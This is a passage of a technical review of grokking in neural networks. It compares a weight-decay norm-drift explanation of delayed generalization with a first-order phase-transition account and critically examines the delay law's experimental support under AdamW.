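# Weight-norm drift under weight decay as an explanation of grokking, compared with the first-order phase transition account

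## Grokking, weight decay and two explanations of the delay

Grokking is a delayed rise in a neural network's test accuracy, long after the network has fitted its training data. For thousands of training steps, the network answers every training example correctly but does little better than chance on unseen examples. Then, with no change in the data or settings, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) described and named the effect.

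Researchers have since proposed several explanations of the delay, two of which seem incompatible because one describes a gradual process and the other a jump. The first starts from weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks every weight of the network a little at each step. On this view, the network generalizes only once this slow shrinkage has made its weights small enough. The second comes from statistical physics and treats grokking as a first-order phase transition, like the condensation of vapour into water. Whether the two explanations actually conflict depends on some definitions that the literature does not always distinguish.

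### The modular addition experiment

Addition modulo a prime p, a form of clock arithmetic, means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by p. With p = 97, 50 + 60 gives 13. The full table has p² entries, or 9,409 for p = 97. The experimenter draws a random fraction of them, often half, as the training set and holds out the rest for testing. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol that doesn't show, for example, that 13 follows 12, so it can learn about a number only from the equations that contain it. Power and colleagues compare the task to filling in a Sudoku. A network that only memorizes the training entries scores 100% on them and about 1% on the others.

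Power and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer, with about 400,000 non-embedding parameters, on twelve such tables. Their best-known curve is for division modulo 97 with half the table in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy barely moved until 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries available, removing 1% of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. Of the training variants they compared, weight decay helped most, more than halving the number of examples the network needed relative to most of the alternatives.

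The famous division curve, however, comes from a run in which Power and colleagues turned off weight decay and extended training to a million steps to show how late generalization can begin. So weight decay is not necessary for grokking in general, and an explanation based on it applies mainly to runs that use it. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, call its role "somewhat debated". They accept that classification networks can grok without it, usually later and less sharply, but they know of no regression task where this happens. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, had reported at least one apparent counterexample, a late, sharp drop in test loss on a molecular regression task with zero weight decay, which they attributed to some implicit form of regularization.

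The grokking delay is T_grok − T_mem, where T_mem is the first step at which training accuracy passes a threshold, usually 99%, and T_grok is the first step at which test accuracy passes its own threshold. Thresholds differ between papers. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (Truong, Doan and colleagues, 2026) uses 99% for training and 90% for testing. The choice seems to matter little for the state of the network at T_grok, since moving the test threshold between 80% and 95% changed the size of the weights at that step by less than 2%.

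In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer with weight decay on half the addition table for p = 97, using ten random seeds. T_mem was 800 steps in nine of the ten runs. T_grok averaged 1,840 steps and the delay averaged 1,000. The individual delays ranged from 800 to 1,400 steps, but these are rather coarse measurements because all the recorded times are multiples of 200. The average delay is still much shorter than the nearly one million steps of the division curve, though the task and the network differ as well as the weight decay.

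### One training step with weight decay

Write θ for the list of all the network's weights. One training step is

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) · θ(t) − η · g(t)

where η is the learning rate, λ the decay coefficient and g(t) the direction that the optimizer computes from the training loss. Under plain gradient descent, g is the gradient of the loss. Under AdamW, the usual optimizer in these experiments, g is a running average of recent gradients divided, weight by weight, by the square root of a running average of their squares. The decay factor stands outside this division, so every weight loses the same fraction ηλ per step. With the common settings η = 0.001 and λ = 1, that is 0.1%.

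The squared norm V is the sum of the squares of all the weights. If g is negligible, each step multiplies V by (1 − ηλ)², which is approximately 1 − 2ηλ. At the settings just given, V then halves about every 350 steps. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) proves that V shrinks geometrically in this way under plain gradient descent, AdamW and two newer optimizers, Muon and Lion, if the gradient of the training loss is small.

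That proviso fails early in training. V typically rises while the network is fitting the training set and falls only afterwards. In the ten runs on the addition table, V_mem, the value of V at T_mem, was about 3,900 in most cases, and V_post, its value on the plateau after grokking, was about 300. The fall looks general, at least with weight decay. In *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), 14 of 20 runs had an appreciable delay, and in all 14 the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. However, a fall in V that accompanies grokking does not necessarily cause it.

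An older way of keeping weights small is to add a penalty, (λ/2)·V, to the loss. The gradient of the penalty is λθ, so a step of plain gradient descent becomes θ − η(∇L + λθ), where ∇L is the gradient of the training loss. This is the step above, rearranged, so the two methods are equivalent if λ is defined consistently. Definitions of λ vary, which often causes confusion. Boursier and colleagues keep the half, but some papers, including Musat's *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025), write the penalty as λV. Its gradient is 2λθ, so the same λ shrinks the weights twice as fast. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017), which introduced AdamW, uses λ for the entire fraction of the weights lost per step, so the matching penalty coefficient is λ/η.

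An L2 penalty is not equivalent to weight decay under Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives. Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same running scale as the loss gradient, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink by a smaller fraction than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no choice of penalty coefficient reproduces weight decay for an optimizer that rescales different weights differently. In the extreme case, the training loss is flat and only the penalty's gradient λθ remains. Adam then divides a running average of about λθ by a root mean square of about λ|θ|, and λ cancels. Each weight moves towards zero by roughly η per step whatever the value of λ, so there is no reason to expect a grokking delay proportional to 1/λ. Readers need to check whether a paper that reports "weight decay" with Adam used an L2 penalty before treating its delays as evidence for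 or against the drift account. The same caution applies, more mildly, to gradient descent with momentum, where *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the equivalence also fails.

### Why many weight settings fit the same data

The zero-loss set contains all weight settings that fit the training data exactly. In a small example from Musat, a model with two weights predicts y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained only on the sum 1 + 1 = 2. Any pair with w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits perfectly, so the zero-loss set is a straight line. Starting from (−1, 1), the model gets close to (0, 2) within about ten steps. There it fits the data but has learned the wrong rule, which ignores the first number and doubles the second. Weight decay then moves it slowly along the line to (1, 1), which is ordinary addition, as V falls from 4 to 2. The test loss takes a few hundred steps to come down, and longer when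 λ is smaller.

In a real network, the set of weight settings that fit the training data is far larger. Some of these settings differ only trivially, since swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs. The difference that matters for grokking is that settings which agree on all training entries can disagree on the held-out ones. For example, a network can fit half of the addition table by storing it or by computing the answers. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse-engineered transformers that had grokked modular addition and found that they turn addition into rotation about a circle, a method that works for every entry. Both kinds of solution have a training loss of about zero, so the training loss cannot favour either, but weight decay can if their norms differ.

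Weight decay need not favour the correct solution. In Musat's example, the lowest-norm solution is the true rule. If the intended rule had been y = 2x₂, the same training example would still have fitted it, but the drift would have carried the model away from a correct answer. Boursier and colleagues state that their theorem on slow drift under weight decay concerns optimization alone and does not imply any improvement on test data. The idea that smaller weights generalize better is a separate assumption, and whether it holds depends on the task.

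The exact zero-loss set is also an idealization for much of the experimental work. Networks that choose among p possible answers usually train on cross-entropy, which approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it. Without decay, the weights of a network that separates its training data perfectly grow without limit, a case Boursier and colleagues exclude from their theorem. With decay, the network settles where this growth and the decay balance, at a loss slightly above zero. For such experiments, "zero-loss set" therefore refers to a region of very low training loss.

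### Drift and exchange of dominance

On the drift account, grokking is delayed because the weight norm changes slowly. In the original version, by Liu and colleagues, a network that starts with large weights quickly finds a nearby solution that fits the training data. The gradient of the training loss is then almost zero, so weight decay drives the remaining motion, lowering the norm until it reaches a range where solutions generalize. The norm shrinks by a fixed fraction per step, so the delay is proportional to 1/(ηλ) and grows only logarithmically with how far the norm must fall, which is the core of the delay law. Liu and colleagues tested the dependence on decay in a toy problem where one network learns to imitate another, starting from weights at twice their usual scale. The number of steps to 95% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the decay coefficient, while the number to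 95% training accuracy did not depend on it.

In the first-order account, the network has two distinct states, for example one in which the hidden neurons have learned nothing about the rule and one in which some of them have specialized in it. Which state is favoured depends on a control parameter, a quantity set from outside such as the amount of data, the noise or the weight decay. An order parameter, such as the overlap between a neuron's weights and the rule, distinguishes the two states. When the control parameter passes the point where both states are equally favoured, the favoured state switches, and the order parameter jumps because there is no stable state in between. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) works this out for networks in equilibrium, meaning they have trained long enough that the starting point no longer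 matters. Equilibrium alone doesn't explain the delay, so the account also needs a metastable state, in which the network remains even though the other state is already more favourable, until noise in the training carries it over the barrier between them. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) proposes this mechanism.

A paper's terminology does not always show which of the two explanations it supports. Truong, Truong and colleagues derive their delay law from the steady shrinkage of V but still call grokking a "norm-driven representational phase transition". *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) describes recent work as converging on a quantitative phase transition, and includes Musat's norm minimization on the zero-loss set in that work. Much of the confusion comes from the word "continuous".

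### Three senses of "continuous"

In the first sense, "continuous" means that the weights change only slightly from one step to the next within a single training run. This holds for any run with a small learning rate. Nanda and colleagues use the word this way when they divide training into three continuous phases (memorization, circuit formation and cleanup) and conclude that grokking is a gradual amplification of structure in the weights rather than a sudden shift. They showed that this structure grows during the plateau, well before test accuracy improves.

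A continuous transition describes how the final state depends on a control parameter c across many runs with different values of c. For example, the order parameter might be zero up to a critical value c₀ and then grow as √(c − c₀). This curve is continuous, but it has a singular point at c₀, where its slope is infinite. At a first-order transition, the order parameter would instead jump at c₀.

A crossover is a smooth change, with no jump or singular point. An S-shaped curve such as 1/(1 + e^(−k(c − c₀))) can be so steep that it looks like a step on a plot, but it is still a crossover if k stays bounded as the system grows. If k increases without limit, the curve becomes a true jump. System size matters because phase transitions in the strict sense exist only in the limit of very large systems. Rubin and colleagues liken this to the way many continuous functions can add up to a discontinuous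 one. We therefore cannot tell from a single network of fixed width whether a steep change is a transition or a crossover.

A smooth path is compatible with all three kinds of change. When vapour condenses, for example, each molecule moves continuously, yet the transition is first-order. In a training experiment, Ersoy and Wiesner placed a linear network with 170 parameters in a less accurate state, separated from the better one by a barrier in the regularized loss. The network stayed there for about 5,500 epochs (passes through the training data) and then left abruptly, although every update was an ordinary small gradient step. Slow, smooth movement of the weights during the plateau is therefore not an argument against a first-order transition.

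A steep accuracy curve is not evidence of a first-order transition. Accuracy measures only whether the correct answer has the highest score, so a small, smooth change in the scores can turn many wrong answers into right ones within a few steps. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) instead looks for a singularity in the outcome of very long training as a function of the training fraction. It finds that perfect generalization is possible only above a critical fraction, and that grokking is pronounced near it. A test of the first-order account has to look for a jump in a similar plot, with a control parameter instead of training time on the horizontal axis, and repeat this for networks of increasing size.

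## The delay law and how well measured delays obey it

Researchers have tested the delay law in several hundred training runs with different learning rates, decay coefficients λ and weight norms. The delay is roughly proportional to 1/λ, over about two orders of magnitude in the best data. The evidence on the learning rate is mixed, and the evidence that the delay depends on the weight norm as the law requires is weak.

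### The range of norms that generalizes

Liu and colleagues first measured how a network's training and test losses depend on its weight norm w, the square root of V. For each value of w, they minimized the training loss over only the direction of the weights, rescaling the weights to norm w after every optimization step, and then recorded both losses. The training loss is L-shaped when plotted against w. It is high when the weights are too small to fit the data, then flat and close to zero. The test loss is U-shaped, with its minimum near some norm w_c. Solutions that generalize therefore lie near a spherical shell of radius w_c, while solutions that only fit the training data fill the space outside it.

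In their toy problem of one network imitating another, w_c was close to the norm of a standard random initialization. They multiplied all the initial weights by a constant and compared three decay coefficients: 0, 0.03 and 1. When the weights started at half the standard size, the network generalized quickly with all three coefficients. When they started at twice the standard size, it failed to generalize without decay, generalized late with a coefficient of 0.03, and generalized much sooner with a coefficient of 1.

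The same manipulation produced grokking on data where it does not normally appear. Liu and colleagues cut the training set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, from 60,000 images to 1,000 and enlarged the initial weights. Test accuracy then lagged far behind training accuracy. On film reviews, a network that started at six times the standard scale fitted its training set within about 100 steps but began to generalize only around step 1,000. Test accuracy rose less sharply than on arithmetic.

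Liu and colleagues suggest that w_c depends on how the network represents its inputs, which could explain why addition modulo p groks even from an ordinary initialization. While each number is still represented by an arbitrary vector, the rest of the network has to learn on the order of p² separate cases, which takes large weights. Once the vectors form an orderly pattern, it has only about p cases to learn, and smaller weights are enough. Consistent with this, the weight norm of a transformer learning addition modulo 113 rose while the network memorized and later fell below its initial value.

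They estimate the delay as log(w₀/w_c)/λ, where w₀ is the starting norm and time is scaled by the learning rate. To check the dependence on λ, they used AdamW to train a one-layer transformer on 30% of the addition table modulo 113. The number of steps to generalization was proportional to 1/λ over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some random seeds were consistently slower than others, but each followed the same proportionality. On MNIST the relation held only for λ between about 0.1 and 1. Below that range the network generalized sooner than expected, perhaps because of implicit regularization, and very large values of λ disrupted the optimization.

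Proportionality to 1/λ is not very specific evidence, however. Liu and colleagues note that Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari had found in 2020, before grokking had a name, that the number of steps to the best test performance goes as 1/λ. And their own more detailed model gives the same scaling for a process that is not just shrinkage. It tracks log w together with a measure of how disorderly the input representation is. After memorization, log w falls at the rate ηλ until the network reaches the edge of the region where the training loss is low. The network then moves along that edge, with the loss gradient cancelling part of the decay, while the representation becomes orderly. The total time is

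(L + h · tan φ) / (ηλ)

where L is the required fall in log w, h is the required change in the representation, and φ is the angle between the edge and the direction of pure shrinkage. More training data makes φ smaller, which would explain why larger training sets grok sooner. The delay is still proportional to 1/(ηλ), although the network spends part of it reorganizing its representation with a loss gradient that is not negligible. The same scaling should appear whenever weight decay is the only thing driving a slow process, whatever the network has to do before it generalizes.

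### From weight decay to a delay

The delay law follows from the geometric shrinkage of V. If the optimizer's direction g is negligible after T_mem, then t steps later

V = V_mem · (1 − ηλ)^(2t) ≈ V_mem · e^(−2ηλt)

Setting V equal to the threshold norm V* and taking natural logarithms gives

grokking delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*) / (2ηλ)

With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, a fivefold fall in V takes about 800 steps, since log 5 is 1.61. A 25-fold fall takes only twice as long. Reducing λ to 0.1 makes both falls take ten times as long.

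This derivation rests on three premises:

- The gradient term is negligible from T_mem until V reaches V*.
- Solutions that generalize have a lower norm than the solution the network memorizes.
- Test accuracy rises at a definite value of V.

The gradient eventually stops being negligible, because V stops falling at V_post, where the gradient balances the weight decay. The law can therefore be accurate only if V* lies well above V_post.

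Generalizing solutions have a lower norm in modular addition, but not in every task. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (March 2026), Truong and colleagues also trained networks on sparse parity. The label in this task depends on whether the number of ones among three hidden positions in a string of 20 to 40 bits is odd or even. In those 15 runs, the final V was 1.6 to 2 times its value at memorization, and the networks generalized no later than they memorized. This agrees with the drift account, in which a delay occurs only if the network has a high-norm stage to leave. But it is a weak test, because there was never a period when these networks had memorized without generalizing.

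The update rule doesn't imply that test accuracy rises at a particular norm. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant can leave all of a network's answers unchanged, so the direction of the weights must also change for accuracy to rise. Truong and colleagues assume a link between norm and accuracy, namely that the test loss exceeds its final value by a fixed margin whenever V exceeds V_post by a fixed amount. Their theorem gives the time V takes to fall, but it doesn't establish that a fall in V leads to generalization.

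### A factor of two

Published versions of the law differ by a factor of two, even when they define λ in the same way. Part of this difference comes from using either the norm w or its square, V = w², and does not change the predicted delay. V shrinks by a fraction 2ηλ per step, twice the rate of w, but log(V_mem/V*) is also twice the corresponding logarithm for w. The formula of Liu and colleagues therefore gives the same delay as the one above.

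Truong and colleagues, however, combine the ratio of squared norms with the rate ηλ, and state that the rate is not 2ηλ. They prove that V shrinks by at least a fraction ηλ per step, which is correct but only about half the actual decrease. The difference doesn't affect a theorem about how the delay scales, which ignores constant factors, but it does affect predictions of the number of steps. In their ten main runs, the fall from V_mem to V_post would take about 2,600 steps at the rate ηλ and 1,300 at 2ηλ, whereas the measured delay averaged 1,000.

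They describe their predicted delays for different primes as using the contraction rate fitted to each run, but for all seven primes the listed values equal log(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ) to within 1%. The fitted rate was about 30% slower than 2ηλ, so using it would have made the predictions longer. For p = 97, the prediction would have been about 1,800 steps instead of 1,322. The measured delay was 950 steps.

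### A theorem for one optimizer, experiments with another

The proof concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which steps along the raw gradient estimated from a random batch of examples, but almost all the experiments use AdamW. When Truong and colleagues tried SGD at their standard settings, η = 0.001 and λ = 1, none of five runs grokked, while all five AdamW runs did. The SGD networks never fitted the training set because weight decay overwhelmed the small raw gradients from the start and drove V almost to zero. This doesn't happen with AdamW because it rescales the gradients before adding the decay.

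The failure does not contradict the theorem, which applies only after memorization. But it means the experiments include no grokking run to which the theorem strictly applies. SGD with weaker decay might have produced one, but the experiments include SGD only at this combination of η and λ.

The theory also assumes that the network's outputs are approximately linear in its weights between memorization and generalization. Truong and colleagues derive a sufficient condition for this, which at their settings requires a width much greater than 2,000, but their transformer has a width of 128. They reply that the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and that V follows an exponential curve almost perfectly in the measured runs. This doesn't seem to resolve the problem, because V falls exponentially in any network whose gradient is negligible, whether or not its outputs are linear in the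 weights. The fit therefore supports the theory's calculation of how the weights shrink, but it can't show that the outputs are linear during that time.

### The weight decay sweep

Of the 293 runs in the March experiments, 258 are on modular addition, 20 on modular multiplication and 15 on sparse parity. For the weight decay sweep, Truong and colleagues kept the setup of their ten main runs, with η = 0.001, and ran ten seeds at each of eight values of λ. They report the delay multiplied by λ and divided by log(V_mem/V_post). Undoing that adjustment gives the delays below. The last column is the delay the plain law would give if test accuracy rose only when V reached V_post. In the settings where nothing grokked, V_post is the norm late in training.

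| λ | Runs that grokked | V_mem | V_post | Measured delay (steps) | log(V_mem/V_post)/(2ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 of 10 | 14,808 | 15,060 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | 14,686 | 11,877 | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 10,272 | 970 | 4,200 | 3,950 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 6,225 | 568 | 2,150 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,648 | 266 | 990 | 1,140 |
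| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 599 | 602 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | 232 | – | – |

As λ increases from 0.1 to 1, the delay falls from about 12,100 steps to 990, a factor of about 12. The slope of log delay against log λ is about −1.09, close to the −1 that exact proportionality to 1/λ would give. The delays are also within about 25% of the values in the last column in all four settings, with no fitted constant.

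Truong and colleagues compare values of T_grok instead of delays. T_grok falls sixfold rather than tenfold over the same range, from 12,700 to 2,100 steps, and they attribute the shortfall to the change in the norms. A simpler explanation is that T_grok includes the time taken to fit the training set, which rises from about 600 steps at λ = 0.1 to about 1,100 at λ = 1. Subtracting this fitting time removes the shortfall.

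The norms change with λ, which complicates the sweep as a test. V_mem is five times smaller at λ = 1 than at λ = 0.1, because strong decay already shrinks the weights while the network memorizes, and V_post is seven times smaller. As a result, log(V_mem/V_post) rises only from 1.94 to 2.28. If the law is right, including this rise should predict the delays better than 1/λ alone, but in this sweep it does slightly worse. The product of delay and λ varies by a factor of 1.27 across the four settings, and by a factor of 1.44 after division by the logarithm.

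None of the 20 runs at λ = 0.01 and below grokked, but they stopped after 15,000 steps, too early to show whether grokking requires a minimum λ. Extrapolated from λ = 0.1, the law predicts a delay of about 120,000 steps at λ = 0.01 and 1.2 million at λ = 0.001. Truong and colleagues say that these runs had no norm gap to drive the transition. At λ = 0.01, however, V had already dropped by 19%, not far short of the roughly 25% that the rate 2ηλ would give, so the drift had started and needed more time.

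The delay law fails when decay is strong. At λ = 2, V_mem was no higher than V_post, so V did not need to fall, yet three networks grokked only after about 44,000 steps on average. Slow shrinkage of V cannot explain this delay. At λ = 5, Truong and colleagues report that decay prevented the networks from memorizing. The law therefore covers a range of λ whose upper limit is set by the need for the network to reach a high-norm solution first.

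### The learning rate

The law is symmetric in η and λ, so a tenfold cut in the learning rate should also lengthen the delay tenfold. In the March experiments, with λ = 1, Truong and colleagues found that the mean T_grok rose by a factor of 57, from 1,760 steps at η = 0.001 to about 100,000 at η = 0.0001. One of the five runs at the lower rate had not grokked when training ended.

They nevertheless report this sweep as confirming proportionality to 1/η, because a straight line fitted to T_grok against 1/η explains 92% of the variance. The line has an intercept of about −10,700 steps, so it gives negative grokking times at the two highest learning rates. The fit looks good only because the slowest runs dominate it. They suggest that V_mem may depend on η, or that the network may need more time after its norm has fallen, but they don't test either idea. When they varied η and λ together on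 a grid, the standard deviation of T_grok · ηλ was 2.7 times its mean, which is hard to read as support for a timescale set by ηλ alone.

A second set of experiments gives a much cleaner result. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (May 2026), Truong, Truong and colleagues trained a similar one-layer transformer at learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.002. The median T_grok was 35,600 steps at the lowest rate and 1,700 at the highest, a ratio of 21 for a twentyfold change in η. Their fitted exponent is 1.02 ± 0.08.

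The March runs computed each gradient from a batch of 512 examples and trained on half of the table, whereas the May runs computed it from the entire training set, which was 40% of the table. Random batches add noise to the gradient, which may plausibly explain the discrepancy, but nobody seems to have tested the effect of this noise separately. For now, proportionality to 1/η is well supported for full-batch training but doubtful for the March setup.

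### How fast AdamW shrinks the norm

The premise that the gradient term is negligible after memorization does not hold under AdamW. In the main setting of the May experiments, the loss gradient at T_mem had a length of about 0.05, while λθ had a length of about 109, so under plain gradient descent the decay would be about 2,000 times as strong as the gradient. But AdamW rescales the gradient, so a weight can receive an update of nearly η per step however small its raw gradient is. Where these updates enlarge the weights, they oppose the decay.

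Truong and colleagues measured the effect directly. They fitted a straight line to log V between T_mem and T_grok and divided its slope by the plain rate 2ηλ. Call the result κ. If the plain law were exact, κ would equal 1. In 39 runs of the one-layer transformer where the line fitted well, the median was 0.24, so V fell about four times more slowly than decay alone would make it. The corrected law is

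grokking delay ≈ log(V_mem/V*) / (2κηλ)

The value of κ was 0.21 for a feed-forward network without attention, 0.37 for one version of a two-layer transformer and 0.175 for another with normalization layers. It typically varied by about 15% among runs with identical settings. κ can therefore be used as a calibration constant for a given architecture, but it differed twofold between the two transformers, so it needs to be measured again for each new architecture.

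Part of the apparent slowness comes from the method of fitting. V approaches a floor above zero, so log V flattens towards the end of the fall, and a straight line fitted to the whole period underestimates the initial rate. When Truong and colleagues included a floor in the fit, the rate was still only 0.31 to 0.86 times 2ηλ, depending on the setting.

This also resolves an apparent contradiction with the March paper, which reports that AdamW accelerates the contraction by 41%. That paper included a floor in the fit and compared its measured rate of 0.0014 per step with ηλ = 0.001. But decay alone shrinks V at a rate of 2ηλ = 0.002, so the measured rate is 30% slower. Both papers therefore find that AdamW shrinks V more slowly than decay alone, though they disagree on how much.

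Nobody has derived κ from the settings of AdamW, which Truong and colleagues rightly call an open problem. They argue in an appendix that AdamW should contract V at least as fast as plain decay does, but their measurements contradict this. They assume there that the rescaled gradient points towards smaller weights, yet they explain κ < 1 by assuming that it opposes the decay.

### Predicting the delay of new runs

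The most useful test of the law is whether constants measured in one setting predict delays in others. Truong and colleagues used ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and p = 97 to estimate κ at 0.252 and V*, the value of V when test accuracy first reaches 50%, at 2,501. They then kept both constants fixed and predicted the delay in runs with other values of η and λ, using the V_mem measured in each run.

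The predictions were off by 17.7% on average for 26 runs of the one-layer transformer on addition modulo 97, even though the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Runs with identical settings differed by about 20%, so a point prediction could hardly do better. The test included three runs at λ = 2, with a median T_grok of 1,400 steps and an error of 15%. Most of the March runs at the same λ and η had failed to grok, so the upper edge of the window evidently depends on details of the setup.

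When Truong and colleagues replaced V* with each run's own V_post as the end point of the fall, the average error rose to 32.8%. The March paper also used the final norm, and its predictions for 60 runs were off by 34.6% on average, with 57 of them too long. Both results make sense if test accuracy rises well before V reaches its plateau.

The prediction cannot be made before training, because it needs V_mem, which the experimenter can measure only once the network has memorized, and two constants taken from runs that have already grokked. Most of its accuracy comes from the factor 1/(ηλ), not from the weight norms. In the nine settings of this test, the median T_grok ranges from 1,400 to 45,550 steps, a factor of 33. Multiplying each median by ηλ narrows the range to 2.8 to 4.9, a factor of less than two, so a forecast based only on the delay being proportional to 1/(ηλ) would already be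 fairly good.

Adding eight runs of the feed-forward network raised the average error only to 18.0%. Four of the ten calibration runs had used the same network, which weakens this result as evidence that the constants carry over to a different architecture. The calibration runs also included three on multiplication.

The law's predictions were less accurate when the prime changed. The error was 9.5% at p = 89, but 46% at p = 67 and 70% at p = 53, where the network took a median of 8,100 steps to grok. The threshold V* at p = 53 is about 1,200 instead of 2,501, and V_mem is about 7,300. Even with these values, the law with the calibrated κ gives a delay of about 3,600 steps, less than half the observed median.

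A smaller prime also means less training data, about 1,100 examples at p = 53 and 3,800 at p = 97. Power and colleagues had shown that the time to generalization can rise steeply as the training set shrinks. The delay law includes the amount of data only through its effect on V_mem and V*, which does not appear to be enough for small training sets.

All this evidence on prediction comes from two preprints by the same four authors, three at a company in Hanoi and one at the Banking Academy of Vietnam, so the May paper is wrong to describe the March result as independent. An independent sweep by Liu and colleagues supports the dependence on λ for modular addition, but it does not test κ or the calibrated threshold.

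### Does the norm set the threshold?

The factor log(V_mem/V*) distinguishes the delay law from a bare 1/(ηλ) rule. Testing it requires runs with different norms but the same η and λ. The March paper reports 49 such runs, on primes from 53 to 127. As p increased, V_mem fell from 5,366 to 3,207, V_post rose, and the delay dropped from 2,086 steps to 585. Truong and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and measured delays.

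The high correlation shows that the measured and predicted delays fall together, but the measured delay shrank by a factor of 3.6 and the predicted one by only 1.7. The training set also grew almost sixfold over this range of primes, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the norm from the effect of more data.

The May experiments help to separate them. In those experiments V_mem rose with the prime instead of falling, from about 7,300 at p = 53 to 14,100 at p = 113, yet the network again grokked sooner at the larger prime, after 2,600 steps instead of 8,100. V* rose by a larger factor, so log(V_mem/V*) fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, much too little to explain a threefold difference in delay. In both sets of experiments, larger training sets went with shorter delays, whether V_mem rose or fell.

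Pooled runs do not support the logarithmic dependence either. The law requires the delay to be proportional to the logarithm of the norm ratio, which means an exponent of 1. When Truong and colleagues regressed the delay on log(V_mem/V_post), they obtained an exponent of −0.91 and explained 8% of the variance. They argue that fitting the decay of V within each run is a more powerful test. These fits are good, with a median R² of 0.97, but they test only whether V falls exponentially, which it could do even if the time of generalization were unrelated to V.

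The logarithm may matter so little because V* is a nearly constant fraction of V_mem. Across 15 settings of the one-layer transformer, V* ranged from about 1,200 to 3,350, but the ratio V*/V_mem was steadier, at 0.195 with a standard deviation of 0.027. For the feed-forward network the ratio was 0.272, again with little variation. If V* is always about a fifth of V_mem, then log(V_mem/V*) is always about 1.6, and the delay becomes 1.6/(2κηλ), which does not depend on the norms.

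These ratios also show how much V falls before generalization. In the main setting V_post is about 4% of V_mem, so V falls by about 96% in total. By the time test accuracy reaches one half, V has fallen by about 80%, roughly five-sixths of the total drop. On a logarithmic scale, where a constant rate of decay covers equal distances in equal times, V is then only halfway to its plateau.

Most of the shrinkage therefore happens before test accuracy rises, as the drift account requires. But a network that memorizes with larger weights also generalizes with larger weights, which would not be expected if generalization began when the weights entered a shell of fixed radius. The proportion of its squared norm that a network loses between T_mem and generalization is stable, and the time needed to lose a given proportion depends on η, λ and κ but not on the starting norm.

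## Why the direction of the weights must change as well as their size

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not make a classifier more accurate if the network is homogeneous. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying every weight by a positive number c multiplies every output by c^L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L · f(θ; x)

For example, a two-layer network with ReLU activations (which replace negative values with zero) and no bias on its outputs has L = 2. If it gives three classes the scores 8, 4 and 2, halving all the weights changes the scores to 2, 1 and 0.5, and the first class still has the highest score. The network therefore assigns every example to the same class as before, although V has fallen to a quarter of its previous value.

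Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, object to the idea that networks generalize when their weight norm is in a narrow range, because a homogeneous network can represent the same classifiers at every norm. A transformer is not exactly homogeneous, since smaller attention weights also spread its attention more evenly, but there is no obvious reason why this alone would make it learn modular addition. The drift account therefore has to explain what changes the direction of the weight vector, and why this takes a time of about 1/(ηλ).

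### Drift within the zero-loss set

The simple law leaves out the gradient of the training loss. If a network has fitted its targets exactly under squared loss, uniform shrinkage makes its outputs too small, and the gradient corrects them. Decay and correction together move the network along the zero-loss set towards smaller weights, rather than returning the weights to their earlier values.

Boursier and colleagues prove a precise version of this for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent at very small learning rates. Time t then stands for the number of steps multiplied by η, so a time of 1/λ corresponds to 1/(ηλ) steps. With F for the training loss, the weights follow

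dθ/dt = −∇F(θ) − λθ

The theorem describes two phases in the limit of small λ. Over any fixed time, the weights approach the path they would take without decay, which ends on a set of critical points, where the gradient of F is zero. Over times of order 1/λ, they approach a path that stays within this set and always moves in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. The switch between the phases comes after a time of order log(1/λ), which is negligible compared with 1/λ.

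The result of training therefore depends on the order in which λ goes to zero and training time goes to infinity. Setting λ to zero and then training forever gives the solution at the end of the first phase. Training forever with a positive λ and then letting λ go to zero gives the solution at the end of the second phase. Boursier and colleagues identify grokking with the case where these two solutions differ.

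The proof rests on two main assumptions:

- F is smooth, and the weights stay bounded when there is no decay. (A further technical condition ensures that they settle at a single point.)
- The critical points form a smooth surface of local minima, and the loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction perpendicular to it.

The first assumption excludes ReLU networks, which have kinks, and the perfectly separable classification problems mentioned earlier. The second excludes places where branches of the surface cross, which occur even in fairly simple problems. In matrix completion, where the task is to fill in the missing entries of a table, Boursier and colleagues obtain a smooth surface only after removing degenerate points, and they leave open how to treat those points.

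The theorem guarantees that the weights approach points where the norm is stationary within the set, but such points need not have the lowest norm.

### How fast the norm can fall

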